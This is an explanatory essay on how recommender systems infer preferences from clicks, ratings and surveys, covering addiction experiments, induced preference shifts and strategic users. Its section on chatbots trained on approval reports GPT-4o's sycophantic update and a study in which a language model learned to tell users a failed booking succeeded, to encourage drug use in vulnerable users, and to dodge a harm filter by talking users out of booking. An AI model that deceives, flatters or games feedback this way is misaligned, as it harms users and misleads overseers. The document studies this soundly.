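The researchers prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second can happen without the user acting on impulse. For example, a long series of videos on mending a bicycle gear may keep a viewer longer than a single video that answers her question. If v falls from 1.5 to 1.2 while q rises from 0.9 to 0.95, sessions double from 10 items to 20 and their value drops from 5 to 4. Maximising engagement does users little harm if nothing on the service is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

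The effect of a design feature also depends on the content. Some apps let people insert reminders to take a break. The model treats these reminders as items that have little pull and little value and leave the user's interest intact. Suppose one item in ten is a break with no pull and no value. When p is 0.8, the breaks raise the value of a session from 1 to about 1.3. When p is 0, the user already has no trouble stopping, and the breaks lower the value from 5 to about 3.9.

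A company could find out what kind of content it has by asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, that would suggest the content is valuable but very moreish. The model contains no estimate of p for any real service.

### How much of their phone use people would give up

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today increases demand for it tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where people use more than they would have chosen for themselves in advance. For an experiment in 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

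To test for habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. In most cases people couldn't override a limit on the spot. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Average use in this group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks. They would have no reason to pay for help cutting their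 use if all of it reflected what they wanted.

Those 22 minutes understate the problem, because an extra half-hour today also increases tomorrow's use. Using an economic model with both effects, Allcott and colleagues estimated that participants would use the apps 48 minutes a day less without self-control problems, a reduction of 31%. That estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to costs, although most of the alternatives they tried made it larger. They describe the 31% as a share of "social media use", a slightly loose label because the total includes web browsers.

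The average also hides large differences between people. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants had answered an advertisement for a study of phone use, so they may not be typical, and the surveys guided them through setting limits to match their stated ideal. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before short-video feeds had spread to most platforms. The 31% is good evidence that the share was substantial among these adults, but the share may be quite different on a service today.

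People can overuse apps and still be better off with them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. The two-system model allows for this, since when p is 0.5 the user wastes an item in every session but still has a net gain of 4.

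### The reply from rational addiction

Some economists would object that a habit can be a good choice. In the theory of rational addiction, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, people know that consuming something now will make them want more of it later, and they take this into account. In this theory, heavy users have weighed the future harm, so their use still reveals a preference. Complaints don't refute this, since a diner may grumble at the bill and still think the meal was worth it. Becker and Murphy also wrote of "beneficial addiction", in which experience of something, such as a style of music, makes it more enjoyable.

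The theory predicts that people who look ahead will cut down on an app as soon as they learn that using it will cost more, so that their habit is weaker when the change comes. To test this, Allcott and colleagues told participants about the $2.50 payments three weeks before they began. Participants reduced their use in those weeks by only 12% of what the theory predicts, and the true effect may have been zero. Yet they had accurately forecast how much the payments would reduce their use afterwards. They knew about the habit but acted as if they didn't, which economists call projection bias. People in the control group also underestimated their future use in every survey, by about six minutes a day on average, even after being reminded of their recent use.

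The demand for time limits is equally hard to explain with the theory of rational addiction, because a person who expects to stick to her plans gains nothing by restricting her future choices. However, these findings are averages, and about 42% of participants did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. Rational addiction, or simple enjoyment, may describe them well. Habit alone is also not evidence of harm, as the theory holds and Allcott and colleagues accept.

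### Habit and tiredness

Psychologists use "habit" more narrowly, for an action repeated so often that it becomes automatic and continues even when it conflicts with a person's goals. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, looked for habit in the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. They adapted models of how fast laboratory rats press a lever for food, replacing food with likes. In some versions, users posted again sooner when their recent posts had earned more likes, while in others they kept up their recent pace regardless of likes. A mixture of the two fitted the data best, and people who posted more often showed more signs of habit.

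If the same is true of watching, the heaviest users supply the most data, but that data is the least informative about what they want. Posting and watching are different activities, though, and the model defines "habit" as keeping to a similar pace, so a person who posts every morning as part of a job would also look habitual.

The evidence on fatigue is much weaker. "Decision fatigue" is the idea that making decisions wears people out, so that they later settle for whatever takes the least effort. Research in other settings gives it little support, though it would explain an evening of autoplay and might lead a company to discount late-night viewing. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) examined 26,501 loan applications and found that a bank's credit officers approved fewer around midday than earlier or later. Baer and Schnall interpreted this as tired officers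 choosing the easier option of refusing, but other features of the applications or the working day could produce the same pattern.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, ran a stricter test. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before studying nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line. They compared nurses working at the same time of day, when morning and afternoon shifts overlapped and some had been working much longer than others. They also compared calls before and after breaks. Tired nurses were no more likely to fall back on their usual judgement or to rate cases as more urgent. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no effect as under the predicted effect. Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016), in *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics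 and Individual Differences*, had earlier failed to find a related effect, in which using self-control leaves people with less of it.

None of these studies involved people choosing what to watch. Viewers may well choose differently at midnight, but that could just as easily be because the house is quiet and the chores are done as because they are exhausted.

### Too much of a favourite

People's tastes wear out with repetition, but the two-system model assumes that items are worth the same to the user every time she opens the app. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) reviews research in which people's liking for music follows an inverted U, rising over the first few hearings and then falling. Listeners tend to replay a new song for a while, then tire of it and stop playing it. A recommender that learns from the replays may keep recommending the song after they have stopped enjoying it.

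In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, modelled what happens when this continues for years. Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* that familiarity makes engagement ambiguous. A song can get low engagement because it is bad or because listeners haven't yet learned to appreciate its style, and high engagement because it is excellent or just because listeners are used to that kind of music.

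One kind of recommender in the model treats engagement as a fixed measure of quality. Suppose a listener would rate a great song 9 when she hasn't heard it for a while and 4 when she has heard it too often, and would always rate a mediocre song 5. The system plays the great song until her enjoyment falls to about 5, then alternates between the two as if they were equally good. Its predictions are accurate as long as it does this, so it never learns that a rest would restore the great song to 9. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that such a system eventually stops trying anything new in the model.

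A recommender that accounts for familiarity can still fail if it plans only weeks or months ahead, because an unfamiliar style may take years to become popular. Hip-hop took about two decades to become the top-selling music in America. Knight suggests that an algorithm testing it on disco listeners in 1978 would have recorded low engagement and stopped recommending it.

In 1,000 simulated trials, listeners were better off in the long run when the system made moderate errors in its recommendations. The errors gave listeners a break from their favourites and let them get used to unfamiliar styles. Larger errors did harm, because the system lost too much information about what people liked.

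Knight's model uses no data from real listeners. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes a field experiment at Spotify that supports part of the model. Personalised podcast recommendations increased engagement but reduced the variety of what each user heard. Narrower listening isn't necessarily boring, though. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) adds that, beyond some point, more novelty no longer helps the user and may reduce relevance.

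Services can also add variety on purpose. In *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, Salvador (2026) reports that a new Spotify system led people to discover up to 14.3% more new podcasts and raised listening outside their habits by up to 5.4%. The tests measured behaviour and did not examine overfamiliarity.

Everyone in Knight's model has self-control. The listener chooses the best of what the system offers each evening, so a time limit would not help her, but a month without her favourite song might.

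### Automatic choices that go well

Someone who puts on a favourite album without thinking has usually chosen well, and deliberating would only have taken longer. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* argues that fast reactions vary less from person to person than considered ones, which makes them easier for a recommender to learn. It also describes quick responses as "often adaptive". They can carry biases about groups of people, but that is a different fault from weak self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that everything that appeals to system 1 makes people worse off. For example, a host who keeps refilling the chips may be doing guests a disservice, but refilling the salad is fine.

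Long sessions can also be satisfying. *Worthy of Your Binge* (Ciulli, Lamberton and Meyer, 2026) found in online experiments that the momentum that drives people to binge on a show also increases their satisfaction with it. A platform that treated every binge as a failure of self-control would penalise some of its most satisfying programmes.

Allcott and colleagues propose distinguishing addictive features from engaging ones by what people would choose in advance. A feature is addictive if people would rather not have it but use it when it is there. It is engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds increase time spent. Autoplay could be addictive for a viewer who sat down to watch one episode and engaging for another who had planned on three. The distinction now matters in court. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms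 negligently and awarded $6 million, in the first of thousands of similar cases to reach trial.

The test gives what people plan to watch priority over what they choose in the moment, and people can reasonably dispute that. But it suggests that choosing to continue after a delay is a better signal than an immediate tap on "continue". In the 2020 experiment, some participants who reached a time limit could extend it only after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. If temptation fades quickly, a person who still wants the video after two minutes is probably choosing much as she would have planned to. The limits that Apple and Google build into their phones mostly let people continue at once.

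## Can preference signals be manipulated?

A tap on "continue" after a two-minute wait may be good evidence of what someone wants if little depends on it. Once a ranking rewards a signal, several parties can gain by changing it. A recommender may score better if its users' tastes shift. Producers can design posts to draw whatever reaction the ranking counts, and users who know the system learns from their clicks can click to influence what it recommends.

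### Tastes that are easier to satisfy

Suppose an app shows a viewer ten videos a day, and she watches 50% of the cookery videos and 30% of the videos about celebrity quarrels. Seeing only quarrel videos for 20 days would give her a taste for them, and she would then watch 80% of them. The company trains the app to maximise the number of videos she watches over 100 days.

| What the app shows | Watched in days 1–20 | Watched in days 21–100 | Total |
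|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery throughout | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Quarrels throughout | 60 | 640 | 700 |

A recommender that optimises only for the next video picks cookery every time, because switching to quarrels would reduce views at first. One trained on total views over 100 days makes the switch despite the early loss. It doesn't need a concept of taste or a plan to change the viewer's. During training it tries different sequences of videos on many viewers, and the training method reinforces those that produce the most views. By day 100 the viewer's clicks are accurate evidence that she prefers quarrels, so nothing in the log looks wrong.

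An induced preference shift is a change in what someone likes that the recommender itself causes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some tastes may produce more engagement than others: the service may have more to offer people with those tastes, or the tastes may be stronger. The paper also points out that engagement measures attach no value to the change itself. A system could change all of a user's tastes and still score well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

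### Simulated users

A recommender trained only to predict the next click should not learn to change its users, since its training doesn't reward later clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this protection can fail. They simulated a simple news service whose recommender was a small neural network trained only to predict which article each reader would click. Putting a topic at the top of the page for one type of reader always raised that type's interest in it, and readers who liked the top article came back more often.

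The researchers then trained 20 such recommenders side by side. Every ten steps, they replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. The predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The audience also changed faster, and typically ended up as a single type of reader. Each recommender was still learning only from the current click, but the selection process favoured recommenders whose earlier choices had made their readers easier to predict.

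Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so they showed only that selection can speed it up. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed about 60%. A company might create similar pressure by repeatedly keeping whichever ranker does best in A/B tests lasting several weeks, although the simulation did not test this. Krueger's team also tried rotating the recommenders among separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in two very simple test problems but not in the news service.

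Carroll and colleagues simulated recommenders that optimise for the long term. The simulated users chose from short lists according to their tastes, which gradually moved towards those they expected the service to satisfy well. The researchers made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so the recommender gained more from serving them. They then valued the chosen items separately by the users' tastes at the time, their tastes at the start, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

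| Tastes used to value the chosen items | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, which is the first row. But by the tastes that users started with, the items it led them to choose were worth nothing. The penalty in the last column changes what the recommender is trained to maximise:

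training score = value by current tastes + a × value by starting tastes + b × value by tastes after random recommendations

Here a and b set how strongly the company discourages shifts, and in this simulation all three terms had equal weight. An item that appeals to the user only after her preferences have shifted now scores lower than one that would also have appealed to her before. The penalty cut the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, though many companies would disagree.

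They also say that they chose a simulation in which the incentive to change people would be visible, and that real services may not all be like this. Nobody could observe users' tastes directly on a real service, so the method infers them from past choices by assuming a rule for how tastes produce choices. It therefore depends on solving the inversion problem first.

### Choosing a baseline

The penalty also needs a standard for what users' tastes would otherwise have been. Their starting tastes are the simplest standard, but using them would penalise a recommender for helping someone discover opera. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the tastes of a person who could see and consider everything available. Since no such person exists, they use the tastes of someone who receives random recommendations, and call the resulting changes "natural".

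Random recommendations also push people in some direction. If two-thirds of the items on a service are about football, about two-thirds of a random feed will be too. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a related effect in a large experiment on real users. One group got posts matched to random taste profiles instead of their own. The random profiles clustered around the average, so the posts were likely to have wide appeal. As a result, feeds changed more for users with extreme tastes than for those near the average.

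People may also not yet know what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns her tastes from what she consumes. She learns most when she tries goods one at a time. If the goods always come in similar combinations, she can't tell which of them she enjoys, and a seller who controls what she sees can keep her mistaken about her tastes. A penalty based on her starting tastes would then preserve that mistake.

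Krueger and colleagues try to remove the reward for changing people rather than penalise change, so they don't have to choose a baseline. Tastes could then still shift in response to good arguments or evidence. But removing the reward is difficult, and their rotation method failed to do so in the news simulation.

### Tests on real users

Feeds can change what people think and whom they follow. In a 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues moved some users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and others in the opposite direction (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The experiment covered 4,965 active users in the United States, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Nature Asia reports that people assigned to the algorithmic feed engaged more with X, adopted more conservative policy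 priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists.

Switching the algorithm off had little effect. People kept following the accounts it had led them to, which helps explain why earlier experiments that only switched algorithms off found so little. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on which party people identified with.

A follow is an explicit signal, so here a recommender helped produce signals it could later learn from. The experiment measured opinions and follows, but did not test whether users' new tastes were easier to satisfy or whether X's ranking benefited from the change.

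Newer simulations use language models to play the users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users were shown only action and horror films, and they tended to rate those genres higher after about 20 pages of recommendations. The simulation mainly tests how well a language model imitates a known effect of repeated exposure. There is now good experimental evidence that a feed can influence people, but the evidence that recommenders gain by making people's tastes easier to satisfy still comes mostly from simulations.

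### Producers who follow the ranking

Producers can see which posts do well and adapt to them, and clickbait is the most familiar result. In 2014 Facebook asked users which headlines they preferred, and 80% of the time they chose ones that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article. Headlines that withheld this information still attracted many clicks, so they rose in the feed. Facebook responded by also considering how long people spent reading the article, much as YouTube had already done with watch time.

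Clickbait can accompany good content. In a 2024 model by Nicole Immorlica, Meena Jagadeesan and Brendan Lucier, creators compete for engagement by investing in quality, tricks or both. Quality and tricks tend to rise together, because a trick that annoys people works only if the content is good enough to keep them. The researchers found the same correlation in data from Twitter. In the model, ranking by engagement can still leave users worse off than random recommendations would.

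The best-known case in politics came after Facebook began in 2018 to favour posts that drew comments and reshares. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from leaked internal documents, that two Facebook researchers had written about a Polish party's social media team in 2019. The team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and said it had made the shift because of the change to the algorithm.

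This was one team's estimate of its own conduct, and a party has reason to blame an algorithm for its attacks on opponents. No comparison shows what the party would have posted otherwise. If the estimate is right, Facebook's old data had become a poor guide, because comments on the party's earlier posts reflected what readers cared about among posts written for various purposes, while the later posts were designed to provoke comments. Readers who preferred the old mixture could no longer choose it, so their behaviour could not reveal that preference.

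### Users who train the system

Users adapt as well. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third group no such information. The player actually chose every song at random in both sessions.

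People who thought that likes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs with the like or dislike button, compared with 6.4 for those who thought that listening time mattered most. The listening-time group also rated about three fewer songs on average than people who received no information, even though neither group's instructions mentioned the buttons. This suggests that people start out believing that likes count.

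The researchers also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people rated 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped three more within the first five seconds. They spent less time on each song, as if giving up some immediate enjoyment to provide more information.

Participants may have been trying to please the researchers. Cen and colleagues reply that people who expected recommendations also used the player's other controls more, which nobody had mentioned to them. That is a reasonable answer, but if people were adapting to get better recommendations, knowing which signal counted should have affected those who expected recommendations more than those who didn't. The researchers found no strong evidence that it did. They suggest that people may strategise out of habit, even when they have nothing to gain.

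In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did such things on real platforms. Some browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. Someone who skips a favourite song for this reason is sending a signal on purpose, which makes the skip explicit. But the log records an ordinary skip, which a recommender will probably treat as evidence that she dislikes the song.

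Strategic behaviour can bring a signal closer to a person's reflective preference, meaning what she would want after deliberation. It also makes the signal depend on what she believes about the algorithm. If a platform announces that likes will count for more, people may give more likes even though what they enjoy hasn't changed. The experiment builds on a theoretical model in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), which examines what happens to platforms when users adapt to their algorithms.

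### Acting together

Some users try to change what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence someone else's feed. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to promote authors from marginalised groups whose books they believe the algorithm suppresses. The paper also uses game theory to examine when such campaigns work.

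In this model, a recommender can't learn everyone's tastes in full, so it keeps the strongest patterns in the table of users and items and discards the rest. Suppose 100 readers each rate a bestseller 1 and nine others each rate a niche novel 1, with zeros everywhere else. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. Here, this is the square root of the number of readers who rated the book, so the bestseller pattern has strength 10 and the niche pattern has strength 3. If the recommender discards patterns with a strength of 4 or less, it learns nothing about the niche readers' taste and recommends the bestseller to everyone.

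Now suppose 40 of the bestseller's readers help the niche novel by rating it 0.7, although they have no interest in it. The weaker of the two patterns rises to about 4.35, so the recommender keeps it. The nine niche readers get their novel, and the 40 helpers still get the bestseller because they rated it higher. If they had rated the niche novel above 1, the recommender would have given it to them too. A campaign therefore has to exaggerate interest enough for the recommender to keep the weaker pattern, but not so much that it recommends the niche novel to the helpers.

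The platform can also gain. Its recommendations are more accurate, and the sum of the ratings rises from 109 to 137, which is a gain if the platform measures success by total engagement. Fedorova and colleagues conclude that a platform may have little reason to stop such a protest. But some of the extra engagement doesn't reflect personal interest in the item.

They also simulated a campaign using data from the book site Goodreads and a recommender based on a language model. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The simulated campaign involved 80% of the users who mainly read popular books, a level of participation few real campaigns could reach. Coordination can also be harmful. The researchers mention bots and mass negative reviews, and people can misuse reporting buttons in a similar way.

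### Chatbots trained on approval

Asking people directly does not prevent manipulation, because a system can also learn to elicit the answers it is rewarded for. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

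Companies train chatbots partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to one of its chatbots added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

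OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at winning approval. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, and it also suspected that changes to the chatbot's memory and training data had contributed to the problem.

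An earlier experiment shows how much further this could go. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. The model learned to say that a failed flight booking had succeeded, because the users couldn't see the error and rated good news highly. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

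The model learned to give such encouragement even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward it. It picked up cues about each user from the conversation, encouraged the few vulnerable users and gave everyone else suitable advice. This combination earns the highest total score, and the company would see little sign of the problem in its average figures. Models trained in this way often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

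The remedies only partly worked. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, and stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They think the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful responses. Such a minority seems likely to exist, but the experiment can't show how often a deployed chatbot would find and exploit these people.

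Companies use such signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot whose responses were scored by how likely users were to give them a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, the predicted rate of these reactions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate, and the reactions were associated with users returning over the long term. But the paper recommends combining the score with checks on accuracy and safety, because the score alone would mostly reward a positive tone.

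Later research finds a smaller role for approval in sycophancy generally. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between chatbot responses. People more often chose the more agreeable response, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. The result depended on who was choosing and how. When a user made an unjustified moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. Annotators in a project designed to collect diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

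Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models had learned most of their sycophancy earlier, from ordinary text and from example conversations their developers had selected.

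These findings make it hard to claim that chatbots flatter people simply because people reward flattery. They don't contradict OpenAI's account, because Yang and colleagues studied small models trained on fixed pairs of better and worse responses, whereas OpenAI had added ratings from its users. A chatbot can also become more agreeable without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

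## How reliable is what people say they want?

People's stated preferences can mislead a recommender even when no system has learned to elicit a particular answer. A viewer may rate the same film differently a month later, copy the rating shown on the screen, or tick "science" as an interest because she intends to read more about it. As with clicks, collecting more answers reduces only the random errors.

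### Ways of asking

| Method | Typical question | When, and of whom | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | How good was this, from one to five? | After watching; anyone who chooses to rate | A few seconds, and some thought about the scale |
| Thumbs | Did you like it? | During or after watching; anyone who chooses to tap | One tap |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two do you prefer? | At sign-up or in a study; whoever takes part | Looking at two items for every answer |
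| Item-level survey | Was this post worth your time? | Soon after seeing the item; a random sample | An interruption |
| Session survey | How was your last visit? | Often at the start of the next visit; a sample | An interruption, and some remembering |
| Topic choice | Which subjects interest you? | At sign-up; every new user | A screen to fill in, and later updates |
| User control | Show me less of this | At any time; whoever finds the option | Often several taps |
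| Outside assessment | Would this person like this film? | After studying the person's history; a paid assessor | Nothing per item, but a stranger sees the history |

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A five-star rating can give up to 2.3 bits but takes longer. The choice of scale also affects the answers. Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, compared rating scales on the film site MovieLens. A choice between "like" and "dislike" skewed answers towards the positive, according to lecture notes by Sami (2009), *Explanations and Interface Variations*.

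With pairwise comparison, people don't have to decide what four stars means. But 20 films form 190 pairs, and even an efficient sorting method can need more than 60 questions to rank the films. Someone may also choose one film over another while finding both dull.

Session surveys can pick up problems that no single item causes, such as a repetitive feed. They are less useful for small decisions, because most changes to a ranking barely affect how people feel about a whole service. An internal Facebook document that Cunningham and colleagues quote called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

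*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a team building a news recommender that looked for research on which method works best. The team found no good evidence, in news or any other field.

A platform can also ask other people to judge what a user would like. In *Standing in Your Shoes* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021), 16 users each rated and reviewed 15 films they had seen, then rated a batch of recommended films. Another 19 people used those first ratings and reviews to guess how each user had rated the recommended films. Their guesses matched the user's own rating exactly 32.9% of the time and came within one point 77.8% of the time.

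Many of those matches could have occurred by chance. Given how often each group used each point on the scale, randomly shuffling the assessors' guesses would have given an exact match about 25% of the time and a near match about 66% of the time. Assessors had most trouble recognising films that the user disliked. Their guesses were more useful for comparing recommenders. When Lu and colleagues ranked six systems by the assessors' guesses, the order correlated at about 0.77 with the order based on users' own ratings. Ranking the systems by how well they predicted users' past ratings gave a correlation of only 0.28. Participants took about two hours on average, so the method suits an occasional test better than everyday ranking.

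### The same film, rated twice

Sami's notes also report that when Cosley and colleagues asked MovieLens users to rate films they had already rated, people gave the same rating 60% of the time. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) had people rate the same films on several occasions. They measured the typical gap between two ratings as a root mean squared error, which gives large gaps extra weight. The error ranged from about 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on which ratings they compared.

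This inconsistency limits how accurate a recommender can appear. Suppose a viewer's opinion of a film stays fixed, and each time she rates it she adds a random error of typical size s. The errors in two ratings are independent, so the ratings differ by a typical amount of

gap = s × √2

A gap of 0.56 stars gives an s of about 0.4. Even a perfect estimate of her opinion would therefore miss her next rating by about 0.4 stars. Averaging four ratings of the film would halve the error, but few people would tolerate being asked four times.

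Behaviour is inconsistent too. The music service Deezer treats playing a song as a positive signal and skipping it, usually within 30 seconds, as a negative one, but a listener may do both with the same song in one week. Deezer's *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) uses this repetition to judge how much to trust the signal. So people's inconsistent ratings are not by themselves a reason to prefer clicks.

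### Copying the number on the screen

Many services display a predicted rating next to an item and then ask the user to rate it. Cosley and colleagues secretly raised some of these predictions, lowered others and left the rest alone. Users' own ratings moved in the same direction as the false predictions. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little.

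*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) measured the effect in three laboratory experiments. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five. Most also saw a made-up prediction of how much they would like it.

| Prediction shown | Average rating if shown before watching | Average rating if shown after watching |
|---|---|---|
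| 4.5 stars | 3.48 | 3.43 |
| 1.5 stars | 2.78 | 2.88 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. If the prediction had changed how people experienced the episode, it should have had more effect on those who saw it before watching. The effect was about the same for those who saw it afterwards, so the prediction probably influenced people while they were choosing their rating. Trust also mattered. When the researchers described the system as tentative and in early development, the gap between ratings given after high and low predictions shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 stars, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

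In another experiment, 61 people rated jokes while seeing a recommender's predictions, which the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 stars. Each star of shift moved the average rating by 0.35 stars. This effect makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. If it overestimates people's ratings of a joke by one star and they then raise their ratings by 0.35 stars, its measured error is 0.65 stars.

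A platform can avoid the problem by hiding its predicted rating until the user has rated the item. That isn't always practical, since people often decide to watch something because of the prediction. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested whether displaying the prediction differently would distort ratings less.

### Wording and crowded scales

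At Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, staff from several platforms said that small changes in a question's wording often produced quite different answers. For example, asking people whether a post angers them can give a different result from asking whether it would anger others. The same goes for asking whether they like a post and asking whether it is "good for the world".

Some of these differences arise because the questions are about different things, not because of errors. A viewer can enjoy a video about a celebrity quarrel and also think the world would be better without it. This becomes a problem when a company treats either answer as a measure of what she wants.

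A company can also choose its question to get a convenient answer. The workshop paper notes that a platform can test wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The survey may still have identified bad posts, but it would be odd to present the results as users' independent judgement of what should appear in their feeds.

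Answers can also bunch at the top of the scale. Several participants said it was hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 out of 5. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so the question hardly separates a video someone quite liked from one they loved. If half the answers are 4 and half are 5, each answer gives one bit of information, no more than a thumbs up or down.

YouTube dealt with this in a 2018 survey by making four of the five options favourable: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This helps to identify the best videos, but displeased viewers have only one option, whether they found the video a bit slow or fraudulent. A company looking for its worst videos would need more unfavourable options.

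### Flattering and hopeful answers

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Someone may say she wants less gossip because wanting it is embarrassing, even if only a company's computers will ever see her answer. An old way around this is to ask whether a post would make "people" angry, which lets her report anger without admitting that it is her own. However, her answer then also includes a guess about how other people would react.

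Aspirational answers are different because people mean them. The Quickflix customers who queued wartime documentaries and then left the discs on the shelf were not trying to impress anyone. Likewise, a new user of a news app may tick "science" because she hopes to start reading about it. The tick will be wrong as a forecast of her clicks, but it may be exactly right as a request for help with that change. A recommender cannot tell from the tick alone whether to treat it as a forecast or a request.

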